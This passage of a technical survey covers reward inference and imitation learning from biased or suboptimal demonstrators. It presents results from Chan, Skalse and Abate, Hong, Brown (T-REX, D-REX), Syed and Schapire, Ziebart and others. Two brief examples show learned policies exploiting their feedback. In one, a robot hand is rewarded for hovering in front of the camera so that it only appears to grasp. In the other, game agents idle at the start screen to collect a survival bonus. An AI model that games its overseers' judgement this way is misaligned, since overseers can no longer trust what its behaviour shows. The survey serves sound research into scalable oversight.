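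In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) looked for the same effect in other biases. They used simulated people, because an experimenter cannot assign a bias to a real person or check what that person truly wants. A standard planner calculates the value of a state by taking the best available action and adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that follows. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time. For example, changing the discount produces short-sightedness, and inflating the probability of good outcomes produces optimism.

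They tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the exact bias and calculated the probability of each reward from a record of up to 30 steps. For seven of the eight, some strength of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality. The exception was a model in which people feel losses and gains unevenly. The comparison somewhat favoured the biases because it used the best setting of each. Extreme settings often made the inference worse.

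A driving simulation shows how a bias can help a learner infer rewards. A car had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to work out which of four rewards its driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged normally. Chan and colleagues scored the inference by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that gives all four rewards equal probability scores 1.386. The learner scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver and 0.690 with the short-sighted one. The second score corresponds to a typical probability of about one half for the true reward.

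The learned rewards also produced better driving. With a different inference method, policies trained on rewards inferred from the driver that planned three steps ahead earned a normalised true return of 0.939, compared with 0.981 for the five-step driver and 0.856 for the seven-step driver. The driver that was most informative by log loss therefore did not lead to quite the highest return.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. The same happens in the 20-choice example. Before seeing any choices, the learner gives A a probability of one half, for a log loss of 0.69. After 20 choices by the person who leans towards B, it gives A a probability of about 1 in 22,000, for a log loss of 10.

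An approximate model may be enough to avoid this damage. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. It also helped to model a person who ignores everything beyond a few steps as someone who discounts the future steeply, although the two biases differ. But they note that the learner still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

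### Mistakes that come from false beliefs

Some systematic errors come from what people believe about the world. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this problem for people who score a machine's behaviour. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who believed it had grasped the ball gave it a good score. A learner that treats these scores as accurate will reward hovering, but one that has information about what the evaluators believed can credit grasping instead.

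Their model describes behaviour by features, such as grasping the ball or moving gently. The score that a person gives is

score = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present × how much they value it),

with the sum running over all the features. If the learner knows the beliefs, each score is a linear equation for the unknown values. Suppose an evaluator believes in every video that the hand both grasped the ball and moved gently. The scores then reveal only the sum of the two values. A video in which the evaluator believes that only one of the two happened would separate them. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

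Nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré also relax the requirement. A model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true one allows, provided the beliefs it includes are varied enough to leave no ambiguity. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this. It also concerns scores rather than demonstrations, for which the analogous step would be to model what the demonstrator thinks each action will do. A pilot who crashes after misjudging gravity would then not appear to have wanted to crash.

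### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies these errors exactly for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. Which errors are tolerable depends on whether the learned reward must rank all policies correctly or only have the right optimal policies.

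The noisily rational model can tolerate many systematic mistakes if only the optimal policies matter. Assuming every action has some chance of being taken, the learned reward has the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state, with ties only between equally good actions. The remaining mistakes can follow any pattern. This condition fails in the biased 20-choice example, where the person takes the best action only a quarter of the time.

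Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and a person picks A 60% of the time, C 25% and B 15%. The learner correctly infers that A is best but wrongly ranks C above B, so it will choose wrongly when A is unavailable. Skalse and Abate proved that the noisily rational model guarantees the right ranking only if it has no error other than the value of β. If the model instead assumes optimal behaviour, any error removes the guarantee, even if the learner only needs to identify the optimal policies.

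These results show whether a guarantee holds, but not how wrong the learner will be if its model of the person is nearly correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for each action with the true ones and is zero when they agree. If a model predicts that someone picks A 73% of the time and they actually pick it 70% of the time, the divergence is about 0.002. With the same prediction for the biased person, who picks A 25% of the time, it is about 0.5.

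Their first result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the force on a joystick. For any recorded data and any positive model error, however small, there is a possible demonstrator for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. In one of their examples, actions range from 0 to 1. The person truly prefers actions near 0, but wildly overvalues an interval next to 1 so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts. If the only recorded action falls in that interval, the learner infers almost the opposite of the true preference.

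This construction puts the person's oddities at exactly the actions that were recorded, which makes it a poor description of most people. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude it. They write the reward in terms of parameters θ and assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ. Roughly, once an action has started to lose favour as a reward parameter increases, it cannot come back into favour as the parameter increases further. With θ* for the true parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, they prove that

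E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where E is the average over possible datasets, D is the average divergence over the states that the person visits, and c measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the model error therefore halves the bound on the squared reward error.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes the kind of tie that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

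Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee may be weak. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that results when the learner misjudges how much a person discounts the future. If there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97, their bound is about 167. The badly biased person in the 20-choice example had a divergence of only 0.5, so this bound rules out very little.

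Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion about such errors in 2024. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. For the standard models, they proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the world, can leave the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

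For example, an error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect. Any reward can be changed by adding a bonus of 910 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the penalty at 910, so the two cancel, and it cannot tell from any behaviour whether the person's reward includes them. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.9, the penalty counts for only 900, and each visit to the kitchen is worth an extra 10. If everything else the person cares about is worth at most 1, a visit to the kitchen outweighs all of it. Larger bonuses and penalties can make the difference as large as one likes.

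Skalse and Abate also showed that the standard noisy models have no general protection against small errors in the observed policy. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.001 more than B picks A 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks A 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the measured frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on people like these, who are almost indifferent to everything, and that restricting the possible rewards could avoid the problem.

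The two analyses are compatible because they allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, including strange ones with large bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume a limited set of parameters that can be identified from the data. A learner is safer when it has good reasons to consider only a few simple rewards, although it will miss the true reward if that is not among them.

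Hong and colleagues' experiments used very simple rewards. In three small mazes, the learner had to infer a single number, the value of reaching a goal, from simulated demonstrators who were either short-sighted or too optimistic about the risk of slipping. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to the ground, the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or had not finished training. In all these tests, the reward error grew with the model error, but less than proportionally.

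They then collected Lunar Lander recordings from ten colleagues at Berkeley and used behavioural cloning to combine them into one "human" policy. This policy had a clear systematic flaw. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so the craft often crashed before it had travelled far enough sideways to reach the pad. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the cloned human policy. As its share rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, with no sign that a small remaining mismatch between the model and the human policy caused a large error.

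This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. The combined policy stood in for ten players, whose separate biases may have partly averaged out. The researchers improved the learner's model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas someone modelling a real person does not know which changes will make the model more accurate. They also measured the error in the inferred position of the pad, not whether a policy trained on that position would land the craft more often than the players did.

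## When is a better result than the demonstrator's guaranteed?

Several researchers have proved that a learner will outperform its demonstrator under certain conditions. Each proof relies on information that unlabelled demonstrations do not contain, such as which features of the behaviour are desirable or how far the demonstrator is from optimal.

### Knowing which features are good

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire tried to remove the limit that feature matching places on the learner's performance. They kept Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of known features, but also assumed that the learner knows the sign of each weight. In a driving task, the learner would know that speed is good and collisions are bad, other things being equal, but not how much speed would make up for a collision.

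A designer can count avoided collisions instead of collisions, so that more of every feature is better and no weight is negative. Syed and Schapire also scale the weights to add up to 1. They then treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)],

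where w is the list of weights, and μ(π) and μ(E) are the feature expectations of the learner's policy and of the expert. The policy π may be a random mixture of several policies. The learner can be sure of beating the expert by v*, whatever the true weights are.

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to pick the weights first. The learner would then know the reward and could follow an optimal policy for it, which does at least as well as the expert.

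The value is positive if some policy improves on the expert in every feature. Suppose the novice with the joystick scores 0.4 for speed and 0.4 for gentleness. A fast policy scores 0.9 and 0.3, and a careful policy scores 0.3 and 0.9. Either policy alone would do worse than the novice if only its weaker feature mattered. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them averages 0.6 on both features, which beats the novice by 0.2 under any weights.

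To find such a mixture, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from every round. With enough demonstrations and rounds, its true return is very likely to be at least the expert's return plus v*, minus a small tolerance.

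This result depends on knowing the sign of each feature. If the designer does not know whether the novice likes speed, the learner must treat both speed and its negative as possible features. Any change in speed then counts as a loss under one of them. Even one such feature reduces v* to zero, because the true reward might depend on that feature alone. If every sign is unknown, the learner can only mimic the expert.

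Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. Learning from this demonstrator, their algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

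It got the same results without a demonstrator, so the improvement in the second case came from the assumed signs. If that driver really wanted to hit cars, the learned policy was worse by the driver's own standards.

Some signs are safe to assume about real people. For example, almost nobody wants a collision. Other signs vary from person to person, and some features, such as the distance to the car in front, are best at a middle level. The designer also has to list the features that matter, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if a weighted sum of them does not quite equal the true reward.

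### How wrong can the learned reward be?

In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues proved a condition for improvement that does not mention signs. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, which may be as complex as the internal activations of a neural network, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The trained policy is certain to earn more than the average demonstration if the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum is larger than the possible loss from errors in the policy and the reward:

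J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

Here J(π*) is the highest possible true return and J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations. The feature mismatch ε_Φ is the largest difference between the trained and optimal policies in the expectation of any one feature, ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor.

The right-hand side limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the optimum. The trained and optimal policies may collect different amounts of the features, which accounts for at most ε_Φ of the shortfall because the weights add up to at most 1. Errors in the reward do the most damage if the learned reward is too low by ‖ε‖ in every state the optimal policy visits and too high by ‖ε‖ in every state the trained policy visits. The difference is then 2‖ε‖ at each step, which adds up to 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ) over an endless discounted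 run. If the sum of the feature and reward terms is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the trained policy must be closer to the optimum than the demonstrator is.

Suppose the shortfall is 5, the mismatch is 1 and γ is 0.9. The condition becomes 5 > 1 + 20‖ε‖, so the learned reward's error must be below 0.2 in every state. With γ at 0.99, the limit falls to 0.02, because errors accumulate over a longer future. If the shortfall and the mismatch are both 1, even a perfectly accurate reward does not satisfy the condition.

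The policy might still outperform the demonstrator in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a fast policy and a gentle one may earn the same return, yet the formula counts the difference in their features as a loss. Every term in the condition except γ depends on the true reward or on the policy that is optimal under it, so an experimenter can check the condition only where that reward is known, which it isn't for a real person.

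Under the theorem, worse demonstrators are easier to beat because their shortfall is larger. But the theorem takes the accuracy of the reward as given, and bad behaviour may lead to a bad reward. The person who picks the better option, A, only a quarter of the time has a shortfall of 0.75 per choice, three times the 0.25 of someone who picks A three-quarters of the time. But from that person's choices, a learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. For a single choice, with γ at 0, the mismatch and the reward error are both 1, so the right-hand side is 3, which is more than the shortfall of 0.75, and the guarantee does not apply.

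### How rankings narrow down the reward

Brown and colleagues argued that ranking the demonstrations would make the learned reward more accurate. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup, leave it alone or knock it over. A recording of someone grasping the cup is consistent with a reward of 1 for grasping and 0 for the other two outcomes. If the cup is later out of reach, that reward gives the robot no reason to leave it alone rather than knock it over. Ranking the three outcomes rules out that reward and the reward that is zero everywhere.

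Each comparison also has a geometric meaning. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, then run X is better than run Y exactly when

w · (Φ_X − Φ_Y) > 0,

where Φ_X and Φ_Y are the discounted feature totals of the two runs. With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. The comparison draws a straight line through the origin and rules out every point on one side of it. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the part that remains is called a half-space.

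Suppose someone prefers a run that scores 6 for speed and 2 for gentleness to one that scores 3 and 5. The weight on speed must then be greater than the weight on gentleness. If the same person also prefers a run that scores 2 for speed and 6 for gentleness to one that scores 4 and 2, the weight on gentleness must be more than half the weight on speed. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are positive. The signs that Syed and Schapire had to assume can therefore be inferred from two comparisons, which also rule out all but about 5% of the possible directions of the weight vector.

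Brown and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, k random comparisons leave about 1/2^k of the incorrect rewards. Seven would rule out more than 99% of them, and ten would rule out about 99.9%. The proof assumes that

- the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, and every comparison agrees with it;
- the comparisons are a random sample of all the correct comparisons between possible runs;
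- each comparison rules out about half of a finite set of candidate rewards, and no candidate is unusually hard to rule out;
- only a small share of the candidates agree with every correct comparison.

They acknowledge that comparisons can't be sampled this way in practice. Real demonstrations tend to resemble each other, so many comparisons rule out nearly the same rewards. Some comparisons also follow from others. Twelve ranked runs give 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply all the rest.

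The improvement theorem requires the largest error in any state to be small, and ruling out most of the candidates does not ensure this either. With 64 features and 11 comparisons, even if only 1/2,048 of the original candidates remain, there are at least 53 independent ways to change the weights without affecting any comparison.

People can often rank runs that they could not have produced, so rankings are easier to get than known signs for every feature. But one mistaken comparison rules out the true reward, and a person may not be able to rank runs of similar quality. Brown and colleagues' method ranks runs without human input by adding noise to a cloned policy and assuming that noisier runs are worse.

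### Doing better on every measure

The guarantees so far compare the learner with an average demonstration, which may be much worse than the best ones. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues instead try to produce behaviour that is at least as good as each demonstration on every measured cost, which economists call Pareto dominance. If a robot is quicker than the novice and bumps the saucer less often, it does better whatever the relative importance of time and bumps. This holds even if each demonstrator has different priorities, which Syed and Schapire's guarantee does not allow.

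One run rarely dominates every demonstration, since some people are quick and rough while others are slow and gentle. The method therefore minimises the subdominance, which measures how far a run is from beating a demonstration by a margin on every cost:

subdominance = Σ max(0, α_k × (learner's cost k − demonstrator's cost k) + 1).

The sum is over the costs, and the margin for cost k is 1/α_k. Suppose the novice takes 10 seconds and bumps the saucer three times, and the margins are 2 seconds and one bump. A robot that takes 8 seconds and bumps the saucer three times has a subdominance of 0 for time and 1 for bumps. If it bumped the saucer only twice, the total would be 0.

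The loss on poor demonstrations soon falls to zero, so they stop affecting training and nobody needs to identify and remove them. Demonstrations that the learner does not beat by more than the full margin continue to shape its behaviour. Their number also limits how often the learner will fail to dominate new demonstrations from the same population. If 20 out of 100 training demonstrations still matter at the end, the learned behaviour will on average dominate at least 80% of new ones.

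Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on cursor movements by 20 volunteers, who each completed 300 tasks of moving a computer cursor to a circle at least 200 pixels away. The costs were the squared position, velocity and acceleration, measured along the line to the target and across it. On tasks held back for testing, the learned cursor path dominated 78% of the human paths. The optimal path for a reward inferred by the maximum-entropy method dominated 50%, or at most 72% after the researchers removed the slowest training demonstrations.

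The researchers chose the six costs and did not measure whether people would have preferred the computed path. The program also calculated a path directly, without having to steer a mouse.

*Superhuman Fairness* applies the same idea to decisions about people, with costs for inaccuracy and for three kinds of unequal treatment between groups. A designer can reasonably assume that fewer errors and smaller gaps are better, so the signs are fairly natural here. The paper aims to outperform error-prone human decision-makers, but its experiments used a synthetic decision-maker with added noise.

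*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* interprets subdominance differently, using Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. It assumes that each demonstrator has standards, such as a maximum acceptable cost for all or part of a run, and that the demonstration met them. A run that is no worse than the demonstration on any cost must then also meet the standards for the whole run, so the learner does not need to know them. The argument fails if the demonstrator was unhappy with the demonstration, as a novice who has just crashed might be.

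The researchers used subdominance as the training signal for a policy, without inferring a separate reward. They tested several versions of the method on demonstrations by partly trained programs in five simulated tasks, and on Lunar Lander demonstrations by non-expert people using a game controller. The table gives true returns for the version that was trained in the simulator and compared whole runs. The averages are for demonstrations held back for testing, and the best scores are for the full sets of 100.

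| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 194 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | 268 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human demonstrators | 173 | 303 | 193 |

The policy beat the average demonstration in every task but beat the best demonstration in only two. In Lunar Lander, it beat the average by 155 points when the demonstrators were simulated but by only 20 when they were people. With the human demonstrations, the other four versions of the method scored between −487 and 6, and the five rival methods scored between −569 and −75. Improving on the human demonstrators therefore depended heavily on the choice of algorithm.

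Dominating many demonstrations does not guarantee a higher average return. In Hopper, a policy trained with GAIL dominated demonstrations 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, but it averaged 601 points, fewer than the demonstrations did. Some demonstrations had very high scores, and the chosen costs only approximated the true reward.

To use subdominance, a designer must supply costs that matter to the demonstrator and know that less of each is better. For Lunar Lander, the costs included squared speed and tilt, which a pilot trying to land safely would presumably want to keep low. In one version, the learner inferred the costs from judgements about which demonstrations were acceptable. This version scored 2,592 in Walker, the highest of any method, but it also produced the −487 on the human demonstrations. The formal guarantee does not apply when the learner infers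 the costs itself.

### Limiting how bad each demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues assume that the learner has an upper limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, and they need neither signs nor rankings. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's gap is within its limit.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose between A, B and C, and only A is worth anything. Ana picks A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, while Ben picks A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time. A is the least common choice in their combined record, so a clone that always copies the most common choice would pick B or C and earn nothing.

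Now suppose the learner knows that exactly one option is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and neither person falls short of the optimum by more than 0.7. The valuable option cannot be B, because Ben never picks it and would fall short by 1. It cannot be C, because Ana never picks that. The learner therefore picks A and earns 1, while Ana and Ben average 0.3.

The assumed limits have to be about right. If the learner assumes a limit of 0.6, it rules out all three options, including the correct one, and if it assumes a limit of 1, it rules out none.

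This approach assumes only a limit on the size of the shortfall, so it does not require a model of how people make mistakes. For the person who picks A only a quarter of the time, a correct limit of 0.75 leaves both A and B as possible answers, whereas the noisily rational model makes the learner confident in the wrong one.

Kim and colleagues proved that adding a demonstrator with a valid limit never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and that a group can narrow the set to rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is optimal or nearly so, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. This narrowing requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out and whose limit is close to their actual shortfall. Ana and Ben do not meet this condition if the learner considers more rewards, such as one where B and C are each worth 0.5. Under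 that reward, both people would average 0.35 and fall short by only 0.15, so the learner could not rule it out.

A reward that gives everything the same value can never be ruled out. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse.

The researchers tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. They used the learned reward to measure how far the return of the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible return, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

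Another experiment trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five calculation tools correctly. The learned scoring rule scored the correct answer above a slightly flawed one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method. Neither experiment compared the return of a newly trained policy with the demonstrators' returns.

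The limits are hard to know for real people. An operator's success rate may give a rough idea of their skill, but calculating their suboptimality gap requires the true reward, which is what the learner is trying to infer. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate validation data. This check requires an independent measure of success, such as whether a robot completed the task.

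## How do algorithms learn a reward that reaches beyond the demonstrations?

Practical algorithms, like the proofs, need some information beyond the recordings about which behaviour is better. It can come from a ranking of the demonstrations, from deliberately making behaviour worse, from estimates of each demonstrator's skill, or from comments on individual actions. Most tests used simulated demonstrators, whose true scores the experimenters knew.

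### Learning from ranked demonstrations

T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, starts from a few runs sorted from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the sum of these over a run is the run's learned return. Brown and colleagues train the network on pairs of runs. If run j is better than run i, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log [exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))],

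where R_i and R_j are the learned returns. The fraction is the probability that a noisily rational judge with β = 1 would prefer run j. If the worse run has a learned return of 1 and the better run has 3, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network has them the wrong way round, the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

This loss doesn't require any demonstration to be good. Suppose three runs of Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, clear 5, 10 and 15 bricks. A reward that counts the missing bricks fits the ranking and gives a still higher score to a run that clears 50. But the network might instead learn to reward some incidental feature that increases over the three runs and is unrelated to performance in others.

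Brown and colleagues found encouraging signs in the learned rewards. In Breakout, the reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had destroyed all the aliens.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to interpret video images. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the runs into short clips and gave each clip the rank of its run. For most of the Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs of clips, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch.

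To reduce such errors, they required the clip from the better run to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise, the network might have to rate the opening of a good game above the later stages of a bad one. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses, so it adds a small assumption about the task. In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained from short clips scored no points, and the researchers had to use nearly complete runs with most frames removed. They also hid the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read them off the screen.

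The last step is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. A program plays the game for 50 million frames and adjusts its policy to collect more of the learned reward. This needs no further human judgement, but requires a simulator or some other safe place to practise.

When the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221.3 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 586.8 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. An agent trained to copy the same demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX fell short only in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. The researchers attribute this to the game's complexity and to a learned reward that extrapolated poorly.

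They also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The table gives the distance travelled. Higher-numbered sets include better demonstrations. The last column is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Robot and set | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by time | True reward |
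|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every HalfCheetah and Hopper setting, and in Hopper it twice came close to matching a policy trained on the true reward. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrator's style limited the gains. The worst demonstrations showed a robot crawling, and the policy learned from them crawled faster. In the second Ant setting, T-REX did far worse than the best demonstration, and the learned reward matched the true one less closely than for the other robots.

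For the fourth column, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by when the demonstrator, a program still in training, had produced them, and assumed that later runs were better. In most settings, this worked about as well as ranking them by quality. A person practising a task could provide such a ranking without extra effort, as long as they are improving.

T-REX also tolerates some errors in the ranking. Brown and colleagues repeatedly swapped neighbouring runs in the first Hopper set, and performance held up well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. But swapping neighbours mostly confuses runs of similar quality, while a judge who misunderstands the task might reverse an important comparison. The researchers' tests with human players and human rankings gave more mixed results than those with simulated demonstrators and true rankings.

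Rankings of this kind need few comparisons. T-REX used at most 66. An earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with comparisons requested throughout training, used 3,400, which a program supplied from the true scores. The earlier method's demonstrations were also on average 38 times better than those for T-REX, but T-REX had the higher final score in three of the seven games that both methods played. The earlier method beat its own best demonstration in only three of nine games, although its better demonstrations were harder to beat.

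Kim and colleagues point out that the theory behind ranking methods guarantees better performance, but doesn't guarantee that they recover the rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is optimal. The robot results illustrate how a reward can favour faster crawling, and so lead to better performance than every demonstration, without favouring the upright run that would be faster still.

### Making behaviour worse on purpose

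D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, ranks runs without human input. Brown and colleagues first train a clone of the demonstrator. They then replace some of the clone's actions with random ones, increasing the share in stages and recording several runs at each stage. The method assumes that noisier runs are worse, so it ranks the runs by noise level. It then proceeds as T-REX does.

For the robots, the researchers used a single demonstration and 20 noise levels, with five runs at each level. For Atari, they used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, with 20 runs at each. Both setups gave the learner 100 ranked runs that no one had judged.

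The noise helps show which features affect the reward. If collisions become more common as the noise increases, they probably lower the reward. If the colour of the floor is the same at every noise level, it probably has no effect.

A simple calculation shows why more noise usually means worse behaviour. Suppose that the clone picks the best action with probability q, that a share ε of its actions are random, and that there are many possible actions, so a random one is almost never the best. The probability of a mistake is then

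1 − q(1 − ε).

If the clone picks a correct action with probability q = 0.6, it makes a mistake 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time when half its actions are random, and almost always when all of them are. Brown and colleagues checked the assumption that noise worsens performance using two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The average return fell fairly steadily as noise increased.

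The assumption fails for someone who does worse than chance. In the 20-choice example, the biased person picked the better of two options, A, only a quarter of the time. A random policy picks A half the time, so adding noise improves the clone. D-REX would still rank the noisiest runs last, and so learn a reward that favours B. Brown and colleagues rule out this case by assuming the clone is much better than random.

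A demonstrator can meet that condition and still have a consistent fault, such as the novice's drift to the right. Random actions make the drift less regular, so it will be most common in the runs that D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward may be higher for runs that drift.

In the earlier comparison with cloning, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Its other results include 247.9 in Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 134, and 2,072 in Hopper, where the best scored 1,168. GAIL scored higher still in Hopper, with 2,700. D-REX was also fairly dependable. In six of the seven Atari games, its worst run scored higher than the demonstrator's worst.

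Some of the Atari gains may have had little to do with the demonstrator's goal. Brown and colleagues also trained a policy on a reward of 1 for every step, which encourages long games. This policy averaged 68.9 in Breakout, above the best demonstration's 59, and 5,583.5 in Beam Rider, above the best demonstration's 2,216. D-REX did better than this simple reward in six of the seven games, so its rewards did reflect more than game length. The clearest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game by doing nothing. The policy trained on the simple reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX beat the best demonstration in both.

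Early versions of D-REX had a similar problem. The learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers fixed this by adding four runs in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, since doing nothing might be the best choice in a very dangerous situation.

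### Does the amount of noise matter?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argued that this is a mistake. They proved that, with one run at each of three noise levels, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle run's learned return is exactly halfway between the other two, whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. But a policy with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none.

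Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks and measured how performance declined. The decline closely followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, whose position and steepness depended on the task. Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), uses this finding in three steps:

1. It applies adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to the demonstrations. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, at the same time, a reward that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. SSRR then adds noise to the policy and records runs at many noise levels.
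2. It scores those runs with the AIRL reward and fits a sigmoid to the scores, which smooths out much of their error.
3. It trains a new reward so that each run's learned return matches the height of the sigmoid at that run's noise level.

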